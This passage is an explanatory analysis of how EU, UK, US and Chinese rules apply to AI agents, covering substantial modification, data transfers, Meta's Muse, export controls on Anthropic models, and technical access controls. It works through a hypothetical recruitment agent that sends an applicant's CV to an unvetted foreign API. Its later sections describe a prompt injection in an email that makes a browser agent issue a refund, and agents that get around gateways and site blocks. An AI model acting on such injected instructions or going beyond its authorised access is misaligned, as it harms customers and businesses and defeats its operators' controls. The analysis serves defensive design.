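A "substantial modification" is a change after the sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The modified system needs a new assessment, and a deployer who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties. The same happens if a deployer changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that connects a meeting-notes agent to its applicant database and has it rank the applicants would become the provider of a high-risk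 system, probably without intending to.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Commission notes that since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have covered agents that deal with people or generate content. It also considers the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents.

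### Jones on agentic tool sovereignty

In a 2025 article for the *European Law Blog*, Lloyd Jones named the problem of run-time tools "agentic tool sovereignty". The term concerns whether states and companies keep control over the tools an agent chooses, often across borders. Ryan Donnelly's *The EU AI Act bends for agentic AI. It need not break* sets out much of the argument to answer it.

Jones notes that some agents call third-party tools on their own initiative and in several jurisdictions. The Act assumes that a system's suppliers are settled before it goes on sale. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of tools or services used in it, covering the information and technical help the provider needs. The provider has no time to negotiate one when an agent finds a tool and calls it a second later. The Act's preamble encourages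 other companies in the supply chain to cooperate but does not require them to.

Monitoring after the sale has a similar weakness. Under Article 72(2), the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. If the agent has called an unknown third party's API, the provider may not know what happened to the data there, and may learn of the call only weeks later.

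Jones concludes that the compliance framework is "structurally inadequate" for such agents. Jones describes a "many hands problem" in which responsibility is spread among the model's provider, the agent's developer, the deployer and the tool's operator, and none of them has a complete picture of the agent's decisions and data flows.

The Stanford working paper *AI Agents Across the Atlantic* raises the concern that European companies' dependence on models, cloud services and APIs controlled by foreign firms leaves gaps in sovereignty and accountability. A German regulator can demand documents from a software company in Munich, but it has much less leverage over an API operator with no office, staff or customers of its own in the EU.

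Jones's objection depends on how freely the agent can choose its tools. An agent can call only the tools that its software offers to the model, and in many products a developer has written that list by hand. The developer of such a product could in principle sign every agreement in advance. The objection applies more strongly to agents that search a registry, write and run their own code, or use a general web browser.

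### Two replies

Donnelly, whose firm Enzai sells software for complying with AI rules, separates whether the Act covers agents from whether its duties suit them. Donnelly finds the definition in Article 3(1) broad enough to cover agents. It includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy" and with implicit as well as explicit objectives, so it covers an agent told to "find the best candidate for this role" that works out the steps itself. It also covers decisions that influence "physical or virtual environments", such as decisions to send an email or change a database.

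On the second question, Donnelly largely agrees with the critics. The rule on substantial modification creates a dilemma when an agent calls a service that nobody anticipated. If each such call counts as a modification, the provider has to reassess the agent every time, which Donnelly calls "plainly absurd", but if none counts, a tool that makes the agent much riskier gets no assessment. Human oversight is difficult too, because an agent may make dozens of small decisions a second.

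Donnelly thinks the EU can fix much of this without rewriting the Act. Technical standards could define suitable oversight for highly autonomous systems, such as limits on what the agent may do and checkpoints at set stages. The Commission could issue guidance on when a tool call amounts to a substantial modification, and could add types of agent to the high-risk list. But Donnelly accepts that the EU would need new legislation to impose duties on tool operators that don't know they are part of an agentic system, and to replace the single assessment with a continuous one. These changes are close to the core of Jones's complaint, so the two disagree more about how much of the Act has to change than about its faults.

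Nannini and colleagues make a stronger claim about the existing law. They distinguish three ways in which an agent can change while it runs:

- It picks tools from a documented catalogue, or adapts within a session. If the provider foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour, it is not a substantial modification.
- It keeps learning after the sale, so that the model itself changes. This may be a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't cover it.
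- Its behaviour drifts. For example, it discovers new ways to combine tools, or builds up a memory over many sessions that changes how it works.

The third is the hardest to assess. A provider that can't detect the drift can't know whether its agent still matches the one it assessed, so it can't show that the agent meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy and logging. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot comply with the Act. They advise providers to save dated versions of the agent's tool catalogue, memory and rules, and to compare its behaviour with the original assessment, with an automatic alert when the difference grows too large.

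This partly answers Donnelly's dilemma. A call to a tool in the catalogue needs no new assessment, but a provider may not sell an agent for recruitment if it lets the agent use tools outside the catalogue without tracing what the agent does. Nannini and colleagues thus see a prohibition where Jones sees a gap in the law, and a prohibition gives providers a reason to restrict the tools. Nannini and colleagues described their conclusion as the current legal position in April 2026, when the high-risk duties were four months away. With the postponement, a recruitment agent doesn't have to meet those duties until December 2027.

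The catalogue can fix a tool's name and version, but the company that runs an API can replace the scoring model behind it overnight without changing either. The provider would notice only if it kept testing the tool with the same inputs. Nannini and colleagues also concede that EU product law has trouble with gradual change. The criteria in the Commission's general test for software include whether an update altered the product's original functions in a way the maker didn't anticipate and whether it changed the hazard or raised the risk. The test works for a dated firmware update but is harder to apply to an agent that changes slightly every week.

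*The EU AI Act is not ready for agents*, a later reply in Tech Policy Press, also finds that the Act covers agents in principle but falls short in practice. One of its objections is that the Act's accuracy requirement assumes there is a correct answer to compare with. A system that reads X-rays can be right or wrong, but there may be several reasonable ways to run a recruitment round, with different tools and different results.

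No court has had to choose between these interpretations, and the Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". The prohibition seems to follow from the provider's duty to show compliance, so it is probably the better interpretation for high-risk systems. It does not cover the many agents that are not high-risk. Nannini and colleagues argue that no EU law requires a general safety check before sale for an agent that is neither high-risk nor part of a physical product. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act can require such an agent to be secure against attackers, but not to avoid harming people in normal use.

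### A recruitment agent in Germany

Suppose a manufacturer in Stuttgart buys a recruitment agent from a software company in Munich. The software company runs the agent on its own servers. The agent reads applications, ranks the candidates and books interviews. It is early 2028, so the high-risk duties apply. The software company is the provider and the manufacturer is the deployer.

One applicant for a welding job has spent ten years at shipyards abroad. The agent can't rate this experience, so it searches a tool registry and finds a screening API. The API is hosted outside the EU, and nobody in Stuttgart or Munich has heard of the company behind it. The agent sends it the applicant's name, CV and certificates. The API returns a score of 41 out of 100, and the applicant falls from fourth place to nineteenth.

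Under the AI Act, the answer depends first on whether the provider's assessment covered the API call. If the API was in the documented catalogue, the agent was working normally. If it wasn't, the call may have been a substantial modification, since an untested score now affects who gets an interview. The consequences under the Act fall on whoever made the modification, but it is unclear who that was. The manufacturer only switched on the product it had bought, and the software company released an agent that could search for tools but didn't choose this one. A regulator would probably hold the software company responsible for releasing an agent with that freedom, and Nannini and colleagues would do the same.

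The software company should also have a written agreement with the API's operator, but it has none. The Act wouldn't require one if the API were a free, open-source tool.

The API's operator may have duties of its own. The Act applies to foreign providers when people use their systems' output in the EU, so an AI service built to score job applicants could be a high-risk system. But its operator may not have intended to serve Europe and may see only a request from a server. If the API is a general service that compares any two texts, or a fixed formula without AI, its operator probably has no high-risk duties. The agent's provider would then have to check the score for bias without access to the system that produced it.

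The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies in full. The manufacturer is normally the "controller", because it decides why and how to process applicants' data. The software company acts for it as a "processor" and needs the manufacturer's authorisation before bringing in another processor. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority has confirmed that an agent's autonomy doesn't shift this responsibility. Its Dutch counterpart has warned that organisations remain fully accountable for the agents they deploy.

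Sending the CV to a separate company outside the EU is a data transfer, even if software did it in under a second. The GDPR allows transfers by three main routes:

1. The Commission has decided that the destination country protects personal data adequately.
2. The sender and the recipient have agreed on safeguards, usually standard contract clauses written by the Commission. The sender must also check that the law of the destination country doesn't undermine them.
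3. A narrow exception applies, for instance because the applicant explicitly agreed to the transfer after hearing about its risks.

An agent can check the first route by itself, since the list of approved countries is public and short. Suppose this country isn't on it. The second route also fails, because nobody signed the clauses or looked at the country's law. The third fails because nobody told the applicant, who applied for a job in Stuttgart, that the data would go to another country. The transfer is therefore unlawful. The manufacturer is responsible for it, and the software company, whose servers sent the data, may be too.

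The GDPR also restricts purely automated decisions with serious effects on a person. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can be such a decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. So if the recruiters only interview the top ten applicants, the API's scoring may count as the decision about this applicant.

| What somebody has to do | Who holds the duty | What remains unclear or undone |
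|---|---|---|
| Assess the agent with this tool | The software company, as provider | If the agent found the tool itself, nobody clearly made the change |
| Explain how the score works | The API's operator, through a written agreement | There is no agreement, and free open-source tools don't need one |
| Check the score for bias | The software company for the whole agent, and perhaps the API's operator | The operator of a general scoring service may have no duty |
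| Make the transfer lawful | The manufacturer, and the software company for what it sends | The duty is clear, but nobody can sign the clauses in time |
| Tell the applicant who received the data | The manufacturer | It may not know that the API exists |

The AI Act and the GDPR thus fail in different ways. The AI Act leaves it uncertain who must assess the new tool. The GDPR gives the manufacturer a clear duty, but the manufacturer can fulfil it only by stopping the agent from sending personal data to companies it hasn't approved. That removes much of the benefit of letting the agent look for tools.

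Later problems are harder to prevent. If the applicant asks for the data to be deleted, the manufacturer should pass the request on to the API's operator, with whom it has no contract. The manufacturer can do this only if the logs show where the CV went.

### Muse and the four UK regulators

Muse, the Meta agent that Amazon blocked in September, arrived in the UK on 24 November 2026. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reported that it had more than 10 million downloads by then. Muse can renew car insurance, chase refunds and buy things online. LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* lists Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Trainline and easyJet among the companies that have agreed to work with it. These companies know that the agent is coming, unlike the operator of the screening API.

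Four regulators share responsibility for such a product. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial services, and Ofcom regulates communications and online safety. They work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

On 30 October the four DRCF regulators published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal agents. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the regulators welcomed these agents but warned of fraud, unexpected data sharing and misleading recommendations. Businesses should consider how users give an agent permission, whether commercial interests affect its advice,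 and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

The regulators followed this with a letter of 16 November to the Chancellor, the AI minister and two other ministers, which the DRCF (2026) also published. According to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), the regulators expect firms to approach them early, to meet the legal requirements before launch, and to assess later changes to the product against the same requirements. This last expectation is the closest UK counterpart to the EU's rule on substantial modification, but there is no fine for ignoring the letter itself.

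Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint that engagement from firms "has not been consistently early or open". Loosemore also criticises the government for not publishing a position on agents that use public services for citizens. An agent that claims a benefit for someone raises harder questions of redress than one that buys a train ticket, and none of the four regulators has public services as its main concern.

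The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said Meta had changed its terms and conditions "to make them fairer" after several weeks of discussions. The CMA did not give details of the altered clauses (Radar Digital, *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA*, 2026), so it is hard to judge how much users gained. The CMA (2026) also reminded companies that their terms must be fair and that what they tell consumers must be clear and complete. It now plans to examine how Muse works in practice.

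Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), its chief executive, Paul Arnold, said the scheme would let the regulator scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops. For an agent that keeps changing, this works better than a single check before launch. But the ICO did not say how often Meta must report, or whether it must report new tools before users get them. Meta could presumably withdraw because the scheme is voluntary, though it would still have to obey data protection law.

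The ICO has not finished its own rules for agents. In the blog post *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, ICO director Malcolm (2026) names changes in an agent's access permissions as a possible security risk and promises guidance in spring 2027, when millions of people could be using Muse. Malcolm's example of an agent that opens a user's contacts to send invitations also involves people who never agreed to anything, as did the WeChat chats on the Doubao phone.

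### When a new tool needs a financial licence

The clearest UK rule on new tools comes from the financial regulator. Meta's Muse can look at a user's bank balances, investments and mortgage and give personal advice on them in the US, but not in the UK. Meta told reporters that it hopes to add a link to UK banks once it has consulted the regulators and holds any licences the law requires.

The FCA set out its position in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published the week Muse launched. Whether a company needs authorisation depends on what its agent does, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. Payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice may all require authorisation. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* adds that some agents may need authorisation at launch, while others may come under regulation as they evolve.

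A household budgeting agent could come to need authorisation through a series of small updates. At first it sorts a user's spending into rent, food and travel. One update then lets it recommend a cheaper loan, and another lets it fill in the application. Legal 500 gives a similar example and suggests that the later steps may amount to credit broking, which requires authorisation. The agent's underlying model and its label as a budgeting assistant might stay the same throughout.

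This test is harder to avoid through careful drafting than the AI Act's test of intended purpose. An EU provider can try to keep an agent out of the high-risk class by excluding recruitment in its instructions, although Nannini and colleagues advise providers to block that use technically too. In the UK, an agent that brokers credit would still fall under the FCA's test even if its terms excluded credit broking. But the test covers only financial services, so an employer in Leeds could use the German recruitment agent without anyone in the supply chain needing a licence. Data protection and equality law would still apply.

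Other tools can bring in other regulators. The law firm Ashurst warns that an agent that gathers information from several websites could count as a search engine under the Online Safety Act. Its provider would then have to assess the risk of users encountering fraud or content that harms children. A developer that adds web search to a shopping agent may not expect the law to treat the agent as a search engine.

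The FCA also raises questions for the companies that agents contact. Banks should work out how to recognise an agent, what it may do, and whether to accept payments it orders. This puts checks on both sides, as Jones would want, but it works only for tools whose operators the FCA supervises.

### Assessment before launch or at each new tool

An assessment before launch lets the provider test the whole agent without hurry before it can harm anyone, and gives a regulator one document to examine. It may be enough for an agent with a fixed list of tools, but it becomes less useful with each tool the agent gains later.

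Reassessing an agent each time it gains a tool keeps the evidence up to date, but it takes more work than testing the new tool alone, because tools can be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that reads email becomes much more exposed to data theft by prompt injection once it can also fill in web forms, and a provider that tests only the form-filling tool would miss this risk. An agent with ten tools has 45 possible pairs, and an eleventh tool adds ten more.

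China's industry ministry requires phone makers to submit a plan before they upgrade a built-in agent, and later decides whether they may formally offer the upgrade. Neither the EU nor the UK goes that far. Both rely on the judgement of the company that wants to release the feature. In the EU, the provider decides whether a change is substantial, and in the UK, the firm decides whether to contact the regulator.

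Clear triggers would leave less to that judgement. Legal 500 proposes some for contracts between businesses, including access to a new category of data, a connection to a new third party and the removal of a confirmation step. A retailer might let an agent check the status of an order but require a separate review before it can ask for a refund. The Spanish data protection authority's guidance suggests another trigger. It says an agent should not be able to do all three of the following without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take actions that affect people. If an agent already had two of these abilities, a tool that added the third would call for a review, but another weather service would not.

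Consumers seem to draw a similar line between information and action. In a survey from a DRCF report, cited by Lewis Silkin, 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. The law firm Wiggin reports that the DRCF has also suggested releasing agents' capabilities in stages so that each one can be monitored in real time. Meta's decision to launch Muse in the UK without bank access roughly matches this approach, although Meta made it under the threat of needing a licence.

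The recruitment agent's provider could take the same approach. It could assess a class of tools in advance, such as services in the EU that don't receive applicants' names, and let the agent choose freely among them. A person would have to approve any other tool. The foreign screening API would then never have received the CV, and the recruiters in Stuttgart would have had to assess the applicant's ten years of shipyard welding themselves or ask the applicant about it.

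## Export controls and access to the models behind agents

An agent needs a model to work, so a state can also restrict agents by restricting access to models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched both off for everyone, and the government lifted the controls 18 days later. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for agents, but left out the usual ways foreign customers use Chinese models over the internet.

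### When using a model counts as exporting it

An export control is a law that forbids transferring listed goods, software or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. It works best on physical goods, because a customs officer can open a crate of chips and hold it at the port. Software is harder to stop because a company can send it as a file, though the foreign buyer still receives a copy.

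A customer may use an AI model without receiving a copy of it. When a consultant in Brussels books a trip through an AI agent in a travel app, the app might send text to a model running in Virginia and get text back. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay in Virginia. If an export means a transfer of technology, no export has taken place. But the consultant's agent can do nearly everything it could do with its own copy of the model, which matters to a government worried about hacking.

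American law can already treat a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", even if the technology never leaves the country. The usual example is a foreign engineer who reads controlled designs in an American laboratory. According to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*, China's Export Control Law has a comparable clause that covers both transfers out of the country and Chinese people or companies providing controlled items to foreigners.

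### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic had announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that both use the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. It lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use.

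In 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as an export control directive that cited national security authorities. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

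In the 30 June letter that ended the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, including deemed exports, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). So the department seems to have controlled the models by requiring a licence for two named products and counting a foreigner's use of them as an export. Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Earlier controls had mostly covered advanced chips and other hardware.

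Anthropic says the letter contained no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had received only verbal evidence, and it reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor software flaws, all already known. Anthropic says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic said in its statement only that it had to disable the models for all customers "to ensure compliance". VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* reports that the company did so because it could not reliably apply a nationality restriction in real time. An ordinary account includes an email address, a payment card and an internet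 address. These suggest where a customer is, but they don't reliably distinguish a French engineer in Boston from an American one. Amazon Web Services, which also offers Anthropic's models, cut off users in all its regions at Anthropic's request.

In late June the government let Anthropic redeploy Mythos 5 to selected organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). MeriTalk reported that by then the company had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government.

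### Whether the order fitted the risk

There is a reasonable case for acting quickly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had kept for selected customers. Testers had not found a way past all of them, but Anthropic thinks somebody probably will eventually. If the warning proves wrong, a government can reverse a shutdown within a day, but it can't undo the theft of a hospital's records. Anthropic also agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

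The company, which received the government's letter on a Friday afternoon, objected to the method and called for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that no provider can make safeguards perfect, and that recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied across the industry. The directive covered all non-Americans, including those living in the United States. Dean Ball, a former White House official, pointed out that people might therefore have to prove their citizenship to use a chatbot, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*.

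Nationality also has little to do with the concern Anthropic describes. An American criminal can use a bypass as easily as a foreign criminal can. A security team at a Canadian bank, meanwhile, may need the model to repair the bank's software. By switching the models off for everyone, Anthropic removed a risk that the directive alone would have left in place.

It is hard to say how serious the bypass was. Most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to play it down. The company was already in conflict with the government over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so critics could suspect other motives. Officials seem to have got something they wanted in the new safeguards, but they may not have needed an export control to get it.

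### China's draft list

China has kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), it bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence to export those on a much longer list. Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's US assets.

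On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to the country's technology export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), the draft would ban the export of six of these AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ban would cover AI systems that write malicious code, adapt it and vary it to avoid detection, if they meet set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would also cover high-performance agents used in such sensitive settings. AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would need only a licence, presumably because defenders look for the same flaws to repair them.

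Agent technology for planning tasks, coordinating several agents and using tools would also need a licence above certain thresholds. The thresholds are based on how deep a task the agent can carry out, how often it succeeds and how well it can operate a system. A company would therefore have to measure what a product can do, rather than rely on the label "agent", to know whether the rule applies.

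The draft covers a large model that meets any one of three thresholds: at least 10^26 computing operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on certain measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and that four had passed the second. The third is vague because the draft names no ranking body and includes measures as different as safety and worldwide usage. The parameter threshold is clearer but easier to avoid, since a developer can build a model just below it.

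A model can also fall under export controls because of its training data. The draft would ban exports of models that companies train on China's "core data" and offer as services, and would require a licence if the training used "important data", with some exceptions. These rules would apply even if the data never leaves China.

### Four ways to serve a foreign customer

China's commerce ministry said the test for remote use is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to a statement that IT之家 (IT Home) reproduced. Jincheng Tongda & Neal apply this test to one restricted model and find that the result depends on how the company delivers it.

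| How the Chinese company delivers the model | Treatment under the draft | Who can cut the customer off later |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it in China and offers an API, app or website | Outside the controls on large models | The company |
| Gives the customer the weights | Needs a licence | Nobody, in practice |
| Runs it in its own cloud abroad | Counts as an export, but may get an automatic licence | The company |
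| Puts a light version on a phone or computer | Outside the controls, though the ministry hasn't defined "light" | Hardly anyone, if the device works offline |

Under this test, Anthropic could have kept serving a customer in Lisbon in June, as long as the model ran on servers in the United States. The ministry wants to keep know-how in China while letting Chinese companies earn money abroad. In June, the Commerce Department wanted to keep foreigners from using the model, which they can do even if the weights stay in the United States.

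The Chinese approach is much easier to comply with, because a company knows where it has sent a file. It does little about misuse from abroad, because someone who wants help breaking into a power company needs the model's answers, not its source code. However, the exclusion for APIs refers to restricted models, so it is not clear that a company could offer the banned malicious-code technology as an online service. The catalogue is also separate from the Export Control Law and its clause on supplying foreigners, so a service that meets the requirements of one might still have to meet those of the other.

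Lawyers disagree about whether an update to a product already sold abroad is a new export. The question arises each time, for example, a Chinese manufacturer sends an improved AI model to a robot it has sold in Europe.

Since the day the ministries published the announcement, and until the final list takes effect, companies must register any export of the 40 technologies in advance, including exports already under way. They must also register any transfer of control of the technology to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk connects this with Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to a takeover by Meta. The Chinese authorities later had the takeover reversed. Under the new rules, a similar sale would need an export licence, even if the company moved to another country first.

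The ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors sees "more than routine maintenance" in the revision because the list targets industries in which China has a growing lead.

### The companies' own gates

AI companies also restrict who may use their most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, to a select group of organisations through Project Glasswing, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. In June, only selected cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers could use Mythos 5, Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* reports. OpenAI's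 Trusted Access for Cyber programme offers fewer restrictions to people who do defensive security work and verify their identity.

These gates depend on what the customer does and whether the developer trusts them. A water company in Spain might get Mythos 5, while an American with no such role would get only Fable 5, with its safeguards. The June directive put nationality ahead of both criteria, so the Spanish water company would have lost access however carefully Anthropic had vetted it.

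For the public version, Anthropic relies more on monitoring customers' use. It keeps their Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards, and can then stop those it detects. This works for customers of any nationality, but a successful attack may be over before anyone notices, and every customer gives up some privacy.

A company that restricts access to its model can check a security team's work before granting access, and can withdraw that access if the team misuses it. But the company also decides alone which hospitals and banks get the best defences, and a rejected applicant may have nobody to appeal to. A government licence could in principle give applicants written criteria and a right of review. The June directive offered neither, as far as Anthropic's account shows.

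### Checking nationality through an agent

To enforce a rule on nationality, a provider needs information that most online services have never collected. An IP address can place a user in Germany, but the user may be an American on holiday, and a virtual private network can make someone in Moscow appear to be in Ohio. A passport check would establish nationality for most people, but the provider would then have to store identity documents for a very large number of customers, and someone who passed the check could still let another person use the account.

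Agents make this harder because the model provider often has no direct contact with the person who benefits. In the trip example, the provider sees only the travel app's key. Greenberg Traurig warns that companies may have to control access through internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that sends requests to a restricted model. In that case, the travel app would have to check the consultant's nationality, as would every other business that had built a product on the same model. Some software switches automatically to the newest model, so a business might come under the rule without having chosen to use a restricted model.

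Sometimes it is unclear whose nationality counts. Suppose a hospital in Ohio has an agent that answers suppliers' emails overnight. A Filipino nurse set it up, an American manager pays for it, and a message from a Canadian supplier starts one run. If an export takes place when a foreigner receives the benefit, the Canadian may be the relevant person, and the hospital knows only the supplier's email address. Technical methods for agent identity can link an agent to the person who authorised it, but they don't normally record that person's citizenship.

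An employer can at least check the nationality of its staff. It would then have to give members of the same team different software depending on their nationality, and prevent their agents from passing a restricted model's answers to colleagues barred from using it. Anthropic faced this problem in June with its own foreign employees, presumably including some who had worked on the models.

### Models that anyone can download

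The US could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with one letter because Anthropic had kept the weights private. If the company had published them, people around the world would have had copies by the time the letter arrived, and no one could have recalled them. When someone runs a downloaded model, no provider is involved who could check the user's nationality or withdraw access, and the user can try to remove the safeguards.

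China's draft export-control list exempts AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic publication, and most of the country's leading AI developers publish their model weights. Companies that want to publish restricted technology in future could get an automatic licence, which the ministry says it would issue almost immediately. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives developers a reason to release large models before the list becomes final. The ministry could still refuse to license training code and other methods that companies have kept private. A refusal would hinder foreign competitors more than it would hinder people who only want to run an agent.

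An order against one company's models also leaves its competitors' models available. A foreign developer who lost access to Fable 5 in June could connect the same agent, with all its tools and passwords, to GPT-5.5 or a downloaded Chinese model, though perhaps with worse results. The systems the agent tried to enter would then have to block it themselves.

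## What technical access controls can enforce

A state that can't keep people from getting a model can still require controls on what agents that use it do. How well these controls work depends on technical details. For example, an online shoe shop might use an agent to answer customers' emails, and allow it to read an order's status but not issue a refund. The shop can enforce this rule reliably if the agent works only through a few defined tools. Enforcement is much harder if the agent also has a browser signed in to the shop's website.

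### From a rule to software

The owner could write the rule into the agent's prompt, but the model might not follow it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tested 15 models against eight attacks modelled on real agent incidents. The models that completed the full test refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes training models to resist such attacks as a useful first filter that gives no guarantee and leaves no record of a decision.

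The shop therefore needs checks outside the model, starting with a policy in the agent's own software. The policy allows the order-status tool and blocks everything it doesn't list, including refunds. It can also restrict a tool's arguments, for example by letting the agent look up only orders from the customer who sent the email.

The order system can also give the agent a token that only permits reading. If a bug then lets a refund request past the policy, the order system will reject the request. This works only if the order system treats reading and refunding as separate permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes how a token can permit more than the policy does, even when the policy is correct. In its example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a token for sending mail in general. The mail service checks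 the token correctly and would still let the agent write to Bob. The shoe shop has the same problem if its order system offers only a single "manage orders" permission.

A gateway, a separate program between the agent and the order system, can make up for this by checking each call. According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), the check must always give the same answer for the same call, identity and policy, so no AI model can take part in the decision. The gateway must refuse the call if the policy is unavailable or the agent's identity record has expired. The agent must be unable to bypass the gateway, and every decision must go into a signed log.

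Tampering with the log also has to be detectable. Kodathala's gateway adds a short digital fingerprint of the previous entry to each new one, so deleting an entry breaks the chain of fingerprints. Someone who controls the whole database could still rewrite the log from the start without being detected, unless the shop keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

Even with all this, the shop has to track what has already happened. Suppose the owner relaxes the rule and allows one refund per order. Two agents working on the same order could each issue one, and an agent that gets no reply might retry even though the first refund went through. Zhou and Zhang suggest that an agent reserve its share of a limit in a common record before it acts, and that the record keep any request whose outcome is unknown. Withdrawing the agent's token blocks the next attempt but doesn't cancel a refund already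 on its way.

### The same shop through a browser

Now suppose the owner gives the agent a browser to check deliveries on a courier's website. An employee has used the same browser for the shop's admin pages and is still signed in. A customer's email contains a hidden instruction to refund an order, and the agent opens the order page and clicks "Refund".

None of the earlier checks stops the agent from issuing a refund through the browser. The policy blocks the refund tool but allows the browser's click tool. The limits on the agent's read-only token don't apply, because the browser sends the employee's login instead. The gateway covers only calls to the order system's API. The order system therefore records what looks like an ordinary refund by the employee.

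The owner would struggle to control an agent by restricting its clicks. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *ceLLMate* that clicking the same spot on the screen can do different things depending on the website, the page and the screen's resolution. Blocking particular pages doesn't work well either. When they stopped an agent from going directly to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

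Their solution is to check the browser's web requests. Whichever button the agent presses, the browser has to send the shop a request, and a refund request looks different from an order status request. A browser extension compares each request with the policy and blocks those the policy doesn't allow. It needs an "agent sitemap", a list of what each kind of request does on a given website. Meng and colleagues expect websites to publish these lists to protect their users. The shoe shop could easily write one for its own admin pages, but a shop that wants to keep agents out, as Amazon does, has little reason to help them work safely.

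### What else the agent can reach

Besides using a browser, an agent that can run code can get around a tool list by writing a short program that sends the refund request. The program needs a connection to the order system and a credential that allows refunds, and on many computers it would have both. OpenClaw, for example, can read the settings where programs often store their credentials.

Kodathala observed this kind of bypass in two agent products. Each had a gateway for sensitive actions but also kept its own built-in tools for running commands, opening files and using the web. The model used the built-in tools and never contacted the gateway.

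The list of tools is therefore a real boundary only if the shop limits three other things as well:

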